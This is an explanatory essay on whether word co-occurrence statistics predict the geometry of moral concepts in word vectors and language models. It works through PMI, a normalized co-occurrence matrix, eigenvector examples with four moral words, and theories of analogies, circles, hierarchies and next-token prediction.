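# Predicting how language models encode moral concepts from the statistics of their training text

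## What it would mean to predict a model's moral concepts from word counts

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing, called the corpus, to predict the next word of a text. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions, where words or passages with related meanings tend to lie near one another. Words for moral ideas, such as care, fairness, loyalty and cruelty, also have positions in this space. Researchers can measure the distances and angles between them, which make up the geometry of those concepts.

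Most of this arrangement must come from the corpus, since a model starts with random numbers and training adjusts them to fit the text. It is much less clear how simple a summary of the corpus could be and still predict the arrangement. One simple summary is a table of how often each pair of words appears close together. If that table were enough, a developer could forecast how a model will arrange its moral concepts before training it, and could work out which documents to add or remove to change those concepts. If the table predicts only part of the arrangement, the developer needs to know which part.

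### Counting neighbours

Two words co-occur when they appear within the same short stretch of text, called the context window. In the phrase "followed by cherry pie, a traditional dessert", a window of four words on either side of "cherry" includes "pie", so the phrase adds one to the count for that pair. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, reports such counts for all of Wikipedia. Near "cherry", "pie" appears 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice. Near "digital", "pie" appears 5 times, "data" 1,683 times and "computer" 1,670 times. "Information" has a similar pattern to "digital", with counts of 5, 3,982 and 3,325 for the same three words.

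In a table of these counts each word has a row of its own. The row is a vector, which is just an ordered list of numbers, and it describes the word by its neighbours. The usual way to compare two rows v and w is cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator multiplies the two rows entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the rows, so that a word does not score highly merely because it is common. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Vectors of raw counts cannot point in opposite directions because counts are never negative. "Digital" and "information" have a cosine of 0.996, although one has roughly twice the counts of the other. "Cherry" and "information" have a cosine of 0.018.

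The idea behind the method dates from the 1950s. The American linguist Zellig Harris pointed out that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost the same contexts, while "lawyer" shares only some of them, and his British contemporary J.R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) shows that Harris considered only the surrounding language, whereas Firth's "company" also included the social situation in which people speak, which tables of word pairs don't record.

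A full co-occurrence table has a row and a column for every word. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion cells, nearly all of them zero. Programs such as word2vec therefore give each word a list of 50 to 1,000 numbers instead of a full row. Training starts with random lists and repeatedly adjusts them. For example, it moves the list for "apricot" closer to the lists of words found near it, such as "jam", and away from those of words drawn at random. The resulting list, called a word vector, is the same for every use of the word. Word vectors reproduce the main patterns of the co-occurrence table once the table is corrected for how common each word is.

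Pair counts lose a lot of information, including who did what to whom, which moral judgments often depend on. "The guard beat the prisoner" and "the prisoner beat the guard" yield the same counts if the window spans the sentence. The counts, and any forecast made from them, also depend on the window size the researcher chooses. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment on the word "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words on each side, its nearest neighbours were other fictional schools. With a window of five, they were Harry Potter characters such as Dumbledore. By analogy, a narrow window might place "loyalty" near other virtues, and a wide one might place it near armies and flags.

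### From word vectors to hidden states

Using a single vector per word is crude because the vector stays the same when the word's meaning changes. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, gives the example of "mouse", which refers to an animal if the mouse ran and a device if it broke, but has the same vector in both cases. Language models process text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for each word, called the hidden state, that takes context into account. "Fair" therefore has different hidden states in "the judge was fair" and "the weather was fair", even though its word vector is the same.

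The difference can grow from layer to layer. For example, "May" is both a month and a common verb. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the prompt makes clear that "May" is the month, the hidden states of the twelve months form an increasingly regular circle in later layers.

A language model has no single place where "fair" is located. Measuring the geometry of moral concepts requires choosing the sentences, the layer and the position in the sentence, and a forecast from word counts may succeed for one choice and fail for another. The best reason to expect some success is that the lowest level of a language model holds one fixed vector for each word or word fragment. Boleda describes these vectors as similar to ordinary word vectors, and as effectively the model's lexicon.

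Researchers have two common tools for finding a concept among hidden states. One is the concept direction, a direction along which texts differ in that concept, much as places differ in latitude along a line running north. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compute a direction for care. They give a model short scenarios that involve care and a contrasting set that does not, record the hidden state at the end of each scenario, average the states in each set, and subtract one average from the other. A new text's score is how far its hidden state lies along this direction. If the direction captures care, a story about a man kicking a dog should score higher than a story about a man wearing pyjamas to the office.

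The other tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states to test whether they contain particular information. A researcher might train one on sentences that people have labelled as describing right or wrong acts, then test it on new sentences. Probes can also detect non-moral information, and they work on word vectors too. Karkada and colleagues, for example, recover the number of a historical year from its word vector with a probe that only takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

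### Two maps of morality

None of these tools provides a list of moral concepts or a hypothesis about which ones belong together. Researchers take both from psychology, mostly from two theories.

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward Moral Foundations Theory in 2004, and Jesse Graham and others have developed it since. They hold that moral judgement rests on several distinct kinds of concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a later and more tentative sixth. They group care and fairness as "individualizing" concerns, which are about how individual people are treated, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" concerns, which are about holding communities together. Given this grouping, we would expect care to lie closer to fairness than to authority in a model's representation space.

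Psychologists disagree about whether the foundations are separate. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that moral judgements largely reduce to perceived harm, so people condemn disloyalty or sacrilege to the extent that they see a victim. The foundations also correlate in surveys, and some studies find that the questionnaire used to measure them has a different structure in different religious and ethnic groups. Yu and colleagues treat separateness as a matter of degree, with several overlapping dimensions.

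The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's value circle arranges ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Compatible values sit side by side and conflicting ones sit opposite, so benevolence is next to universalism and across from achievement and power. Some of the values, such as hedonism, are not moral in the ordinary sense, but they cover what people weigh against their duties. Surveys in more than 80 countries broadly support the circle. Researchers disagree about where one value ends and the next begins, and about how to measure them. Schwartz and colleagues redrew the boundaries in 2012 to make 19 values. In surveys, respondents tend to rate almost everything as important, and the usual corrections for this limit which statistical methods researchers can use.

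The Schwartz circle is a good candidate for a theory based on word counts, because Karkada and colleagues have already used such a theory to explain why the word vectors for the months form a ring. They find that how often two months co-occur depends almost entirely on the time between them, and they prove that this regularity produces the ring. Value words might behave similarly, with co-occurrence falling steadily as the distance between them around the Schwartz circle grows. Testing this requires counting words in text, because surveys of what people value don't measure co-occurrence.

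Using either map as an answer key requires some care. A researcher who sorts scenarios into five piles and computes a direction for each will get five directions, whatever the true number is, so the useful evidence is how well those directions separate new texts. Even then, agreement between a model and a map is weaker support for the map than it looks, because a web-scale corpus probably includes a good deal of writing about the map itself.

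### Four claims

"Word counts predict a model's moral concepts" could mean several things. It helps to separate four claims, in rising order of strength:

1. Read-out: researchers can recover moral concepts from a model trained on text alone.
2. Geometry: pairwise word counts predict the distances and angles among those concepts.
3. Editing: when someone changes the corpus and trains again, the new counts predict how the geometry changes.
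4. Behaviour: counts predict what the model does, such as which acts it condemns or what advice it gives.

Each claim needs its own evidence, yet authors and readers often take evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, Yu and colleagues find separable directions for all five foundations in base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and conclude that moral structure can emerge "from the statistical regularities of language alone". The finding is good evidence for the read-out claim, but they use only hidden states and human labels and don't compare them with word counts. The "statistical regularities of language" include word order, grammar and the course of an argument over several pages, and any of these could be responsible for the moral structure.

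To test the geometry claim, a researcher would compute the similarity of each pair of moral words from the corpus counts, measure the similarity of the same pair in the model, and check how well the two sets of values agree. Fifty words would give 1,225 pairs. Even good agreement could be misleading, because moral words divide sharply by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is). A prediction that got only this division right could score well while missing everything that distinguishes care from loyalty. Karkada and colleagues predicted the geometry from counts for months, years and places, and found a close match in both word vectors and language models. They did not study moral words, whose relations to one another are far less orderly than those between months.

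The editing claim is stronger because a match on one corpus could have a common cause. People associate cruelty with suffering, and this shapes their word pairs, grammar, stories and arguments. A model might learn the association from the stories, and the pair counts would still match its geometry. We can only tell whether the counts themselves matter by changing them. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from a table of Wikipedia counts, the months still formed a circle, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" tied each month to its time of year. Similarly, deleting every sentence that contains both "loyalty" and "betrayal" might do very little if words such as "oath", "flag" and "deserter" carry the same pattern. To pass this test, a theory has to predict which edits will have no effect as well as which will have one.

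Predicting a model's moral concepts from word counts would not be enough to predict its behaviour. A model with an accurate map of moral concepts could use it to give kind or cruel advice, just as a novelist needs a good sense of cruelty to write a convincing villain. Later training as an assistant can also change what a model does with concepts it already has. In steering experiments, researchers add a concept direction to a model's hidden states while it runs and observe how the output changes. Yu and colleagues shifted models' answers to moral questionnaires in this way. These experiments connect geometry to behaviour, but they connect word counts to behaviour only if the part of the geometry that changes the answers is also the part that the counts predict. Testing this requires measuring word counts, geometry and behaviour for the same model.

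## How word counts determine the arrangement of word vectors

The claim that word counts determine the arrangement of word vectors is largely mathematical. Researchers can calculate from the counts which vectors a program such as word2vec will learn, and where the counts follow a simple pattern, they can prove what shape the vectors will form. They have tested these proofs only on months, places, plants and animals, so any conclusion about moral words is still an inference.

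### The table that word2vec compresses

Word2vec keeps two vectors for each word, one for its use in the middle of the window and one for its use as a neighbour. Training raises the dot product of two vectors (the numerator of the cosine formula) when their words occur together, and lowers it for pairs the program draws at random. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) worked out where these two effects balance.

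Let P_i be the share of the text that word i makes up, P_ij the share of co-occurring pairs that consist of i and j, and k the number of random words that the program draws for each real neighbour. At a dot product of x, the upward pressure is proportional to P_ij / (1 + e^x) and the downward pressure to k P_i P_j / (1 + e^−x). They are equal when

x = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)) − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which is the logarithm of the ratio of how often they co-occur to how often they would if they were independent. PMI is zero when a pair co-occurs as often as chance predicts, positive when it co-occurs more often, and negative when it co-occurs less often. Training pushes the dot product of each pair's vectors towards the pair's PMI, apart from the constant log k.

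Word2vec can't match the PMI table exactly. The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its own value without affecting the others, which in general requires vectors about as long as the vocabulary. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and one random word per neighbour. The result was 31% away from the best possible value of the training objective with 100 numbers per word, and 7% away with 1,000. A word vector is therefore a compressed version of a row of the PMI table, and their result doesn't show what the compression keeps.

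Word vectors chosen to minimize the total squared error are poor. The logarithm of a ratio near zero is a very large negative number, so most of the squared error comes from word pairs that hardly ever co-occur, and fitting those pairs uses up the vectors' capacity.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a different table for which the guess works. They replaced word2vec's training objective with a polynomial that nearly equals it when the dot products are small. They also gave each word one vector instead of two, and weighted the pairs so that very common words such as "the" do not dominate. They then proved that training minimizes the total squared difference between the dot products and the normalized co-occurrence matrix, M*:

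M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The numerator of M* is the excess of observed over expected co-occurrence, and the denominator is the average of the two. If r is the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence, then M* = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1). For ratios near 1, M* is almost the same as log r. Unlike log r, M* stays between −2 and 2, so a pair that never co-occurs has an entry of −2 instead of minus infinity.

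The proof is about a simplified word2vec, so an experiment tested how much the simplification matters. It used 2 billion words of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. On a standard set of analogies ("man is to woman as king is to what?"), ordinary word2vec scored 68.0%. Vectors calculated directly from M*, without training, scored 66.3%. Vectors calculated in the same way from the PMI table scored 8.4%, or 50.6% with its negative entries set to zero. The calculation from M* took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. This is good evidence that M* contains nearly everything that word2vec extracts from a corpus, although the comparison did not include other popular programs such as GloVe or the largest training runs.

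### Four moral words

The best compression of M* consists of its leading eigenvectors. Suppose every word has a score, such as +1 for good words and −1 for bad ones. Multiplying these scores by M* replaces each word's score with a weighted sum of all the scores, using the word's row of M* as the weights. This usually changes the pattern of scores. If it instead multiplies every score by the same number, the set of scores is an eigenvector and the number is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues account for most of the table. Each word's vector consists of its scores on the leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue.

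An invented example with four words makes this concrete. "Kind" and "cruel" belong to the care foundation, and "fair" and "unjust" to fairness. Suppose that the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence is 4 for a word with itself and 1.5 for two words at the same pole of different foundations, such as "kind" and "fair". For opposite poles of one foundation, such as "kind" and "cruel", it is 1, and for words that differ in both respects, such as "kind" and "unjust", it is 3/7. The formula then gives this table:

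| M* | kind | cruel | fair | unjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| cruel | 0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| fair | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| unjust | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |

If the good words score +1 and the bad words −1, the new score for "kind" is 1.2 − 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.4. "Fair" also gets 2.4, and "cruel" and "unjust" get −2.4. Every score has been multiplied by 2.4, so good/bad is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.4. Scoring care words +1 and fairness words −1 gives another, with eigenvalue 1.6. Giving all four words the same score gives a third, with eigenvalue 0.8. The last one scores "kind" and "unjust" +1 and "cruel" and "fair" −1, and its eigenvalue is 0, so it adds nothing.

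Before taking the square roots, we scale each set of scores so that its squares add up to 1, which makes every score ½ or −½. The word vectors are then:

| | good/bad | care/fairness | constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.775 | 0.632 | 0.447 |
| cruel | −0.775 | 0.632 | 0.447 |
| fair | 0.775 | −0.632 | 0.447 |
| unjust | −0.775 | −0.632 | 0.447 |

Subtracting "cruel" from "kind" leaves (1.55, 0, 0), and so does subtracting "unjust" from "fair". This miniature language therefore has a single direction from bad to good that applies to both foundations. The calculation produced this direction from word counts alone, without any measure of goodness.

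The similarity of two words also depends on how many dimensions the vectors have. With all three dimensions, the cosine between "kind" and "fair" is 0.33. With two, the vectors keep only good/bad and care/fairness, and the cosine falls to 0.2. With one, only good/bad is left and the cosine is 1, so the two virtues become indistinguishable. Two researchers could therefore start from the same word counts and get different similarities between care and fairness because they chose different numbers of dimensions.

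Stopping training early has the same effect as shortening the vectors. Karkada and colleagues showed in the 2025 paper that a model starting from very small random vectors learns the eigenvectors one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue, and that the time each takes is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. Part of their argument for random starts has been derived but not yet fully proved. In the example, the model would learn good/bad in about two-thirds of the time it takes to learn care/fairness.

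In a real corpus, good/bad may not be the first component. On Wikipedia, the words closest to the first component are personal names such as "Jones" and "Gary". The second component is about government and the third about geography, reflecting the topics Wikipedia covers. By the hundredth component, the closest words no longer share a visible theme. A contrast between pairs of words also need not have its own component. The difference between "went" and "going", for example, is spread over a handful of leading components, several of them related to history or change over time. Adding components to the vectors at first captures more of what such word pairs have in common, but later mostly adds noise. A moral contrast may well behave the same way.

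The four words also have their own table, whereas real moral words share one with the rest of the vocabulary. In their 2026 work on months and years, Karkada and colleagues found that about half of the eigenvalues of M* for Wikipedia are negative. A model with one vector per word has to drop the negative eigenvalues, while a model with two can use them, but the distances among its word vectors then follow an altered table whose eigenvalues are all positive. Computing that table requires the counts for every word. When Karkada and colleagues used only the counts among the words they were studying, they predicted the relative sizes of the components well but usually missed the overall scale.

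### When opposites keep company

In the example, "kind" and "cruel" co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts. Real antonyms often appear together because writers contrast them, as in "good and evil" or "just or unjust". Suppose instead that "kind" and "cruel" co-occur three times as often as chance predicts, as do "fair" and "unjust". The entries for both pairs in M* rise from 0 to 1. The good/bad eigenvalue falls from 2.4 to 1.4, while the care/fairness eigenvalue rises to 2.6 and that of the constant pattern rises to 1.8. The fourth eigenvalue becomes −1, and a model with one vector per word leaves it out.

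Good/bad is now the weakest of the three usable patterns. With all three dimensions, "kind" has a cosine of 0.52 with "cruel" and 0.10 with "fair". With two dimensions, "kind" and "cruel" have the same vector, which encodes that both words are about how people treat one another but not which of them is praise. In this example, good/bad outranks care/fairness only when "kind" co-occurs more with "fair" than with "cruel".

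A large vocabulary weakens the effect. "Kind" also appears near "gentle" and "generous", and "cruel" near "torture" and "beat". If good words tend to occur with other good words, a good/bad pattern can survive even though a few antonym pairs also occur together. We should still expect pair counts to separate moral topics better than they separate praise from blame within a topic.

### Parallelograms from yes/no attributes

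Because kind − cruel equals fair − unjust, the four word vectors form the corners of a parallelogram. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves when this happens, assuming among other things that the vectors reproduce the table exactly. The condition requires a shifted version of PMI to be the same for every word pair in the analogy, so "kind" and "cruel" would have to be associated exactly as strongly as "fair" and "unjust". The proof identifies the pattern to look for in the counts but doesn't explain why a language would have it.

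Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They assume that each word is a list of yes/no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence is a product with one factor for each attribute. The factor is 1 + s if the two words share the attribute's value and 1 − s if they differ, where s measures how strongly that attribute affects co-occurrence.

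The proof uses the fact that a logarithm turns a product into a sum, so every entry of the PMI table becomes a constant plus a separate contribution from each attribute. With d attributes, such a table has at most d + 1 eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, and each word's score on each of them is also a constant plus one contribution per attribute. Switching an attribute from no to yes therefore moves every word's vector by the same amount in the same direction, which is what a parallelogram requires.

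The four-word table has the same structure. Each entry is 0.2, plus or minus 0.6 depending on whether the words share a pole, plus or minus 0.4 depending on whether they share a foundation. For "kind" and "fair" this gives 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.4. The raw ratios of 4, 1.5, 1 and 3/7 cannot be written as a sum of this kind. If we use them in place of M*, the fourth pattern gets an eigenvalue of 1.93 instead of 0. The score on that pattern rises from "cruel" to "kind" but falls from "unjust" to "fair", so the cosine between the two differences drops from 1 to 0.36 and the four words no longer form a parallelogram.

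If the theory is right, vectors made from logarithms should solve more analogies than vectors made from raw ratios. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with 19,544 analogies from 13 families, such as adjectives with their superlatives and countries with their nationalities. The logarithms did better, and their accuracy levelled off as the vectors grew longer. In simulations, the parallelograms also persisted despite random noise and the removal of 85% of the possible words. This support for the theory is indirect, because the experiment shows only that analogies behave as they would if attributes acted independently. Most of the families are also about grammar or geography, and moral attributes may not be independent. For instance, being an insult might change which words appear near a word much more for sanctity than for fairness.

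The theory also allows antonyms to co-occur to some extent. "Kind" and "cruel" differ in one attribute and share all the others, so the product of their factors can be well above 1. But the theory does not allow "kind" to co-occur more with "cruel" than with a close synonym such as "compassionate". Even where real text breaks this rule, the effect may be small, because Korchinski and colleagues proved that changing a few word pairs hardly affects the leading eigenvectors of a large vocabulary.

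### Circles and curves from continuous attributes

Some attributes are a matter of degree or position. For these, Karkada and colleagues assume in the 2026 paper that the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two words along the attribute, as they found for the months.

In a table with this property, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. A wave that rises and falls once over the year has twelve monthly heights, which can be used as scores. Multiplying these scores by the table adds together shifted copies of the wave, with pairs of copies shifted equally far in each direction. The sum is the original wave made taller or shorter, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same is true of every wave that fits into the year a whole number of times. Except for the fastest, these waves come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with the same eigenvalue,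 and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

The counts also determine which waves dominate. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between two months. For many evenly spaced words, each wave's eigenvalue is then proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), where k is its frequency and σ is larger when co-occurrence falls off more slowly. Slower waves have larger eigenvalues, so the two leading dimensions show a plain circle. A third dimension adds a faster wave, which bends the circle into a saddle shape, like a Pringle.

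Historical years form a sequence that does not wrap round. The researchers proved that the eigenvectors are still waves, but the ends of the sequence shift their frequencies away from whole numbers, and the first two dimensions show an open, bent curve. The vectors for the years from 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves except for kinks around the two world wars, which occur because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, so there was no exact formula to test. But calculations from the distances between states gave patterns that vary slowly across the map, and the word vectors had similar patterns.

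*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the test of month names on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, about 17 million words. The gap between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their entries in M*. The average cosine between a month's predicted and actual position was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. The paper also proved a more general theorem about any family of words with a symmetry, meaning a way of exchanging the words that leaves M* unchanged. The symmetry determines the possible shapes of the vectors, and the counts determine only how large each part is.

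Their best test of the general theorem treats the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales as words. Moving a piece to a new key or turning its chords upside down should leave the counts roughly unchanged. If this symmetry were exact, 19 numbers could fill a table that otherwise needs 300. Those 19 numbers account for 82% of the variation in the real table. The theorem predicts that the two leading dimensions arrange the chords in the circle of fifths, and the predicted and actual positions have an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

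Four words are too few to tell a circle from a parallelogram. If we change the invented table so that "kind" has an entry of 0.2 with both "fair" and "cruel", keep its −0.8 with "unjust", and treat the other words the same way, the good/bad and care/fairness eigenvalues are both 2 and the four words form a square. A square is a parallelogram, and its corners are also evenly spaced points on a circle. To tell the two theories apart, we need to add words that belong between these four.

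### Coarse-to-fine splits from hierarchies

Many words form hierarchies, such as owl, bird and animal, where each word names a kind of the next. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, take their hierarchies from WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones. They assume that the entry of M* for two words is positive and depends only on the number of steps between them in the tree, decreasing with each step. In Wikipedia-style counts, the average entry over many pairs does fall roughly exponentially with distance, though individual pairs vary around it.

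The proof uses a tree in which every branch splits in two. Swapping the two branches below any word leaves all distances, and therefore M*, unchanged. This lets us choose eigenvectors of only two kinds. Some give the same score to every word at the same level of the tree. Others are zero except below one branching point, where they give opposite scores to the two sides. For instance, one of these separates animals from plants, and another separates birds from fish. The part of the table that governs a small split also appears inside the part that governs a larger one, so by a standard theorem the leading eigenvalue of the larger part can't be smaller. The vectors therefore separate animals from plants before they separate birds from fish.

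To test this, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 15-word trees from WordNet for each starting word. They compared the leading eigenvectors of the real word vectors with the predicted ones. The match was consistently better than with shuffled labels, both for trees starting from "organism" and for those starting from the more abstract "cognition". But shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat. A stricter test would compare the tree with another plausible arrangement of the same words. They also left out words with more than one sense in their word list, which would be harder to do with moral vocabulary.

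Moral words organized in a hierarchy can have a very different geometry from words organized by independent attributes. Suppose "kind" and "cruel" sit together on a care branch, with an entry of 0.4, and "fair" and "unjust" sit on a fairness branch, also with an entry of 0.4. Every pair from different branches has an entry of 0.1, and each word still has 1.2 with itself. The constant pattern now has an eigenvalue of 1.8, and the pattern separating care from fairness has 1.4. The other two patterns, "kind" against "cruel" and "fair" against "unjust", each have an eigenvalue of 0.8. The differences kind − cruel and fair − unjust are at right angles, so each foundation has its own direction from bad to good and the two share none.

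### What each map of morality would imply

If words for related moral ideas co-occur more often, each psychological map implies one of these shapes. This is an inference, because none of the proofs was tested on moral words.

Moral Foundations Theory fits two of the shapes, under different readings. If every foundation has virtues and vices, and virtue and foundation affect co-occurrence independently, the words should form parallelograms. The steps from "cruel" to "kind", from "unjust" to "fair" and from "treacherous" to "loyal" should then be parallel. Foundation has five values rather than two, but Korchinski and colleagues note that their model extends easily to attributes with more than two values. If we instead emphasize the grouping into individualizing and binding foundations, the theory looks like a hierarchy. The first split should separate care and fairness from loyalty, authority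 and sanctity, and later splits should separate the foundations within each group. The angle between kind − cruel and fair − unjust would help to decide between the two readings. It should be close to 0° if virtue is an independent attribute, and close to 90° if virtue versus vice is only the last split in the hierarchy.

Schein and Gray hold that moral judgement is mostly about perceived harm, which suggests a continuous attribute with two ends. Moral words, including those for disloyalty and sacrilege, should then lie along an open curve, ordered by how much harm they suggest. Plotted in two dimensions, such a curve can bend far enough to look like most of a circle, so a researcher looking for Schwartz's circle of values would need to check whether the ends meet.

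Schwartz's value circle implies a closed ring, as with the months, so the two leading eigenvalues should be about equal. But people write about freedom and security together, or tradition and change, precisely because they conflict. If opposite values co-occur often, the wave that completes one cycle around the ring weakens and the wave that completes two cycles strengthens. The two-cycle wave has the same height at opposite points, so if it dominated, benevolence would have nearly the same position as the values it conflicts with, even if Schwartz's theory were right about people.

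Moral vocabulary may not have a regular enough pattern for any of these predictions to hold. Storan and colleagues point out that many families of words will lack the symmetry that their theorem requires. Moral words also have other common meanings, and giving each word a single vector mixes these with the moral one. "Kind" often means "type", "just" often means "only", and "fair" can mean a carnival.

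Storan and colleagues ran into this problem with stars and constellations. In their 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the association between two names had almost no correlation (0.01) with how close the objects are in the sky, because other uses of the names dominated the counts. In four guides for stargazers, with only 131,000 words in total, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. The researchers had picked these four from 24 astronomy books for passing this same test, so the figures do not show how common the pattern is in writing about astronomy. Someone looking for the value circle could turn to books on ethics, where "just" usually means "fair", but the counts from those books would not necessarily predict the vectors of a model trained on the whole web.

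## How far the result carries over to language models

Word2vec learns from a table of word pairs, so theorems about the table also apply to the word vectors. Almost all current language models are transformers. The theorems about M* do not cover these models, because they predict each word from the whole text before it, often thousands of words, and take word order into account.

Pair counts may still matter, because earlier research cited by Karkada and colleagues found that language models learned correlations between pairs of words before more complicated patterns. If later learning builds on earlier learning, pair counts could have a lasting effect on the geometry. This is only a plausibility argument. Some researchers have looked for a proof that applies to next-word prediction, and others have compared predictions from counts with the geometry of real models.

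### Which words can come next

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table of word pairs with one that has a row for every word and a column for every context, or distinct sequence of preceding words. Each entry is the fraction of the context's occurrences in which that word comes next, and most entries are zero.

A language model has a fixed output vector for each word. It scores a word as the possible next one by taking the dot product of this vector with the hidden state for the context. The difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose that only "kind" and "cruel" ever follow "Everyone said the nurse was", 90% and 10% of the time. Training then settles on a difference of log 9, or about 2.2, between their scores. A word that never follows the context should have a probability of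 zero. No finite difference in scores achieves this, so training keeps widening the gap. Zhao and colleagues prove that the scores approach a sum of two parts:

scores ≈ L_in + R · L_mm

L_in stays finite and encodes how often each word follows each context. L_mm depends only on which entries in the table are zero. R grows without limit, so L_mm eventually determines the direction of every vector.

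Suppose "kind" and "cruel" are also the only words that follow "Everyone said the guard was", but with the percentages reversed. Both contexts have the same possible next words, so their hidden states converge on the same direction and their cosine approaches 1. The model still predicts the right percentages, because L_in remains in a part of the space at right angles to L_mm. A researcher who measured only the angle between the hidden states would miss that one context usually leads to praise and the other to blame.

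Zhao and colleagues also offer a simple approximation for words, in which two words have similar output vectors if many contexts allow both. "Kind" and "cruel" fit many of the same gaps, so their vectors are close together even if the words never appear in the same sentence. Opposites were already a problem for pair counts, and this theory gives a separate reason to expect the problem.

The proof assumes that the network can give each context any hidden state, that hidden states have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, and that training continues until the error is as low as the data allow. A four-layer transformer met these conditions, with 128 dimensions for 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts from simplified children's stories. Its similarities closely resembled the predicted ones. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, does not meet the second condition, because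 it has 2,304 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 256,000. Training of large models also normally stops well before the error is as low as possible. The zeros are also sensitive to errors in the text, since a single misprint can replace one with a nonzero value, and that misprint then counts as much as a thousand ordinary uses.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, asked whether the pattern of zeros contains recognizable concepts. They used singular value decomposition, which does for a rectangular table roughly what eigenvectors do for a square one. In a toy corpus of sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the largest component separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer learned broad categories such as "animals" within 20 passes through the data,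 and finer ones such as "lives in water" between 40 and 200. As with word2vec, the theory predicts that the model learns larger components sooner, although the proof replaces the usual training objective with squared error.

The results were less clear on text from children's stories and Wikipedia, with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. Most single components had no clear meaning. Grouping words by their signs on five to seven components produced recognizable categories, but these were mainly grammatical, such as past-tense verbs and prepositions. If grammar takes up the largest components, the difference between care and fairness is probably in much smaller ones.

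The researchers found richer groups of meanings in GPT-2, an older language model. They decomposed the model's own word vectors because decomposing the table for its training text would have taken too much computation. This part of the study therefore doesn't test whether the statistics of the text predict the geometry.

### Hidden variables behind the text

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, assume that hidden binary variables, such as royal or not royal and male or female, underlie every text. The text so far determines some of these variables, and the next word reveals the rest. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

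They prove that a direction for gender appears if the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open. The logarithm of these odds equals the difference between the scores of "king" and "queen", and also between those of "man" and "woman". The vectors king − queen and man − woman therefore have the same dot product with the hidden state of every such context, so they are identical within the space those hidden states span. The odds are the same in all these contexts if the variables are independent.

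Moral words are unlikely to meet this condition. The same direction could run from "cruel" to "kind" and from "unjust" to "fair" only if the odds of praise rather than blame were the same for care as for fairness. The odds would also have to be the same in every context that leaves the verdict open, whether the text is about nurses or tax collectors.

Jiang and colleagues agree that the condition is too strict for real language, and they give another argument that does not need it. Some contexts determine the variable's value, so the wrong value has zero probability. As training reduces the error in small steps, it keeps lengthening king − queen and man − woman along the direction that best separates male contexts from female ones. The two differences therefore end up parallel, even if gender is not independent of the other variables. The proof covers only a simplified part of the training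 problem. It also relies on contexts that rule out a value completely, whereas "Everyone admired her because she was so" only makes "cruel" unlikely.

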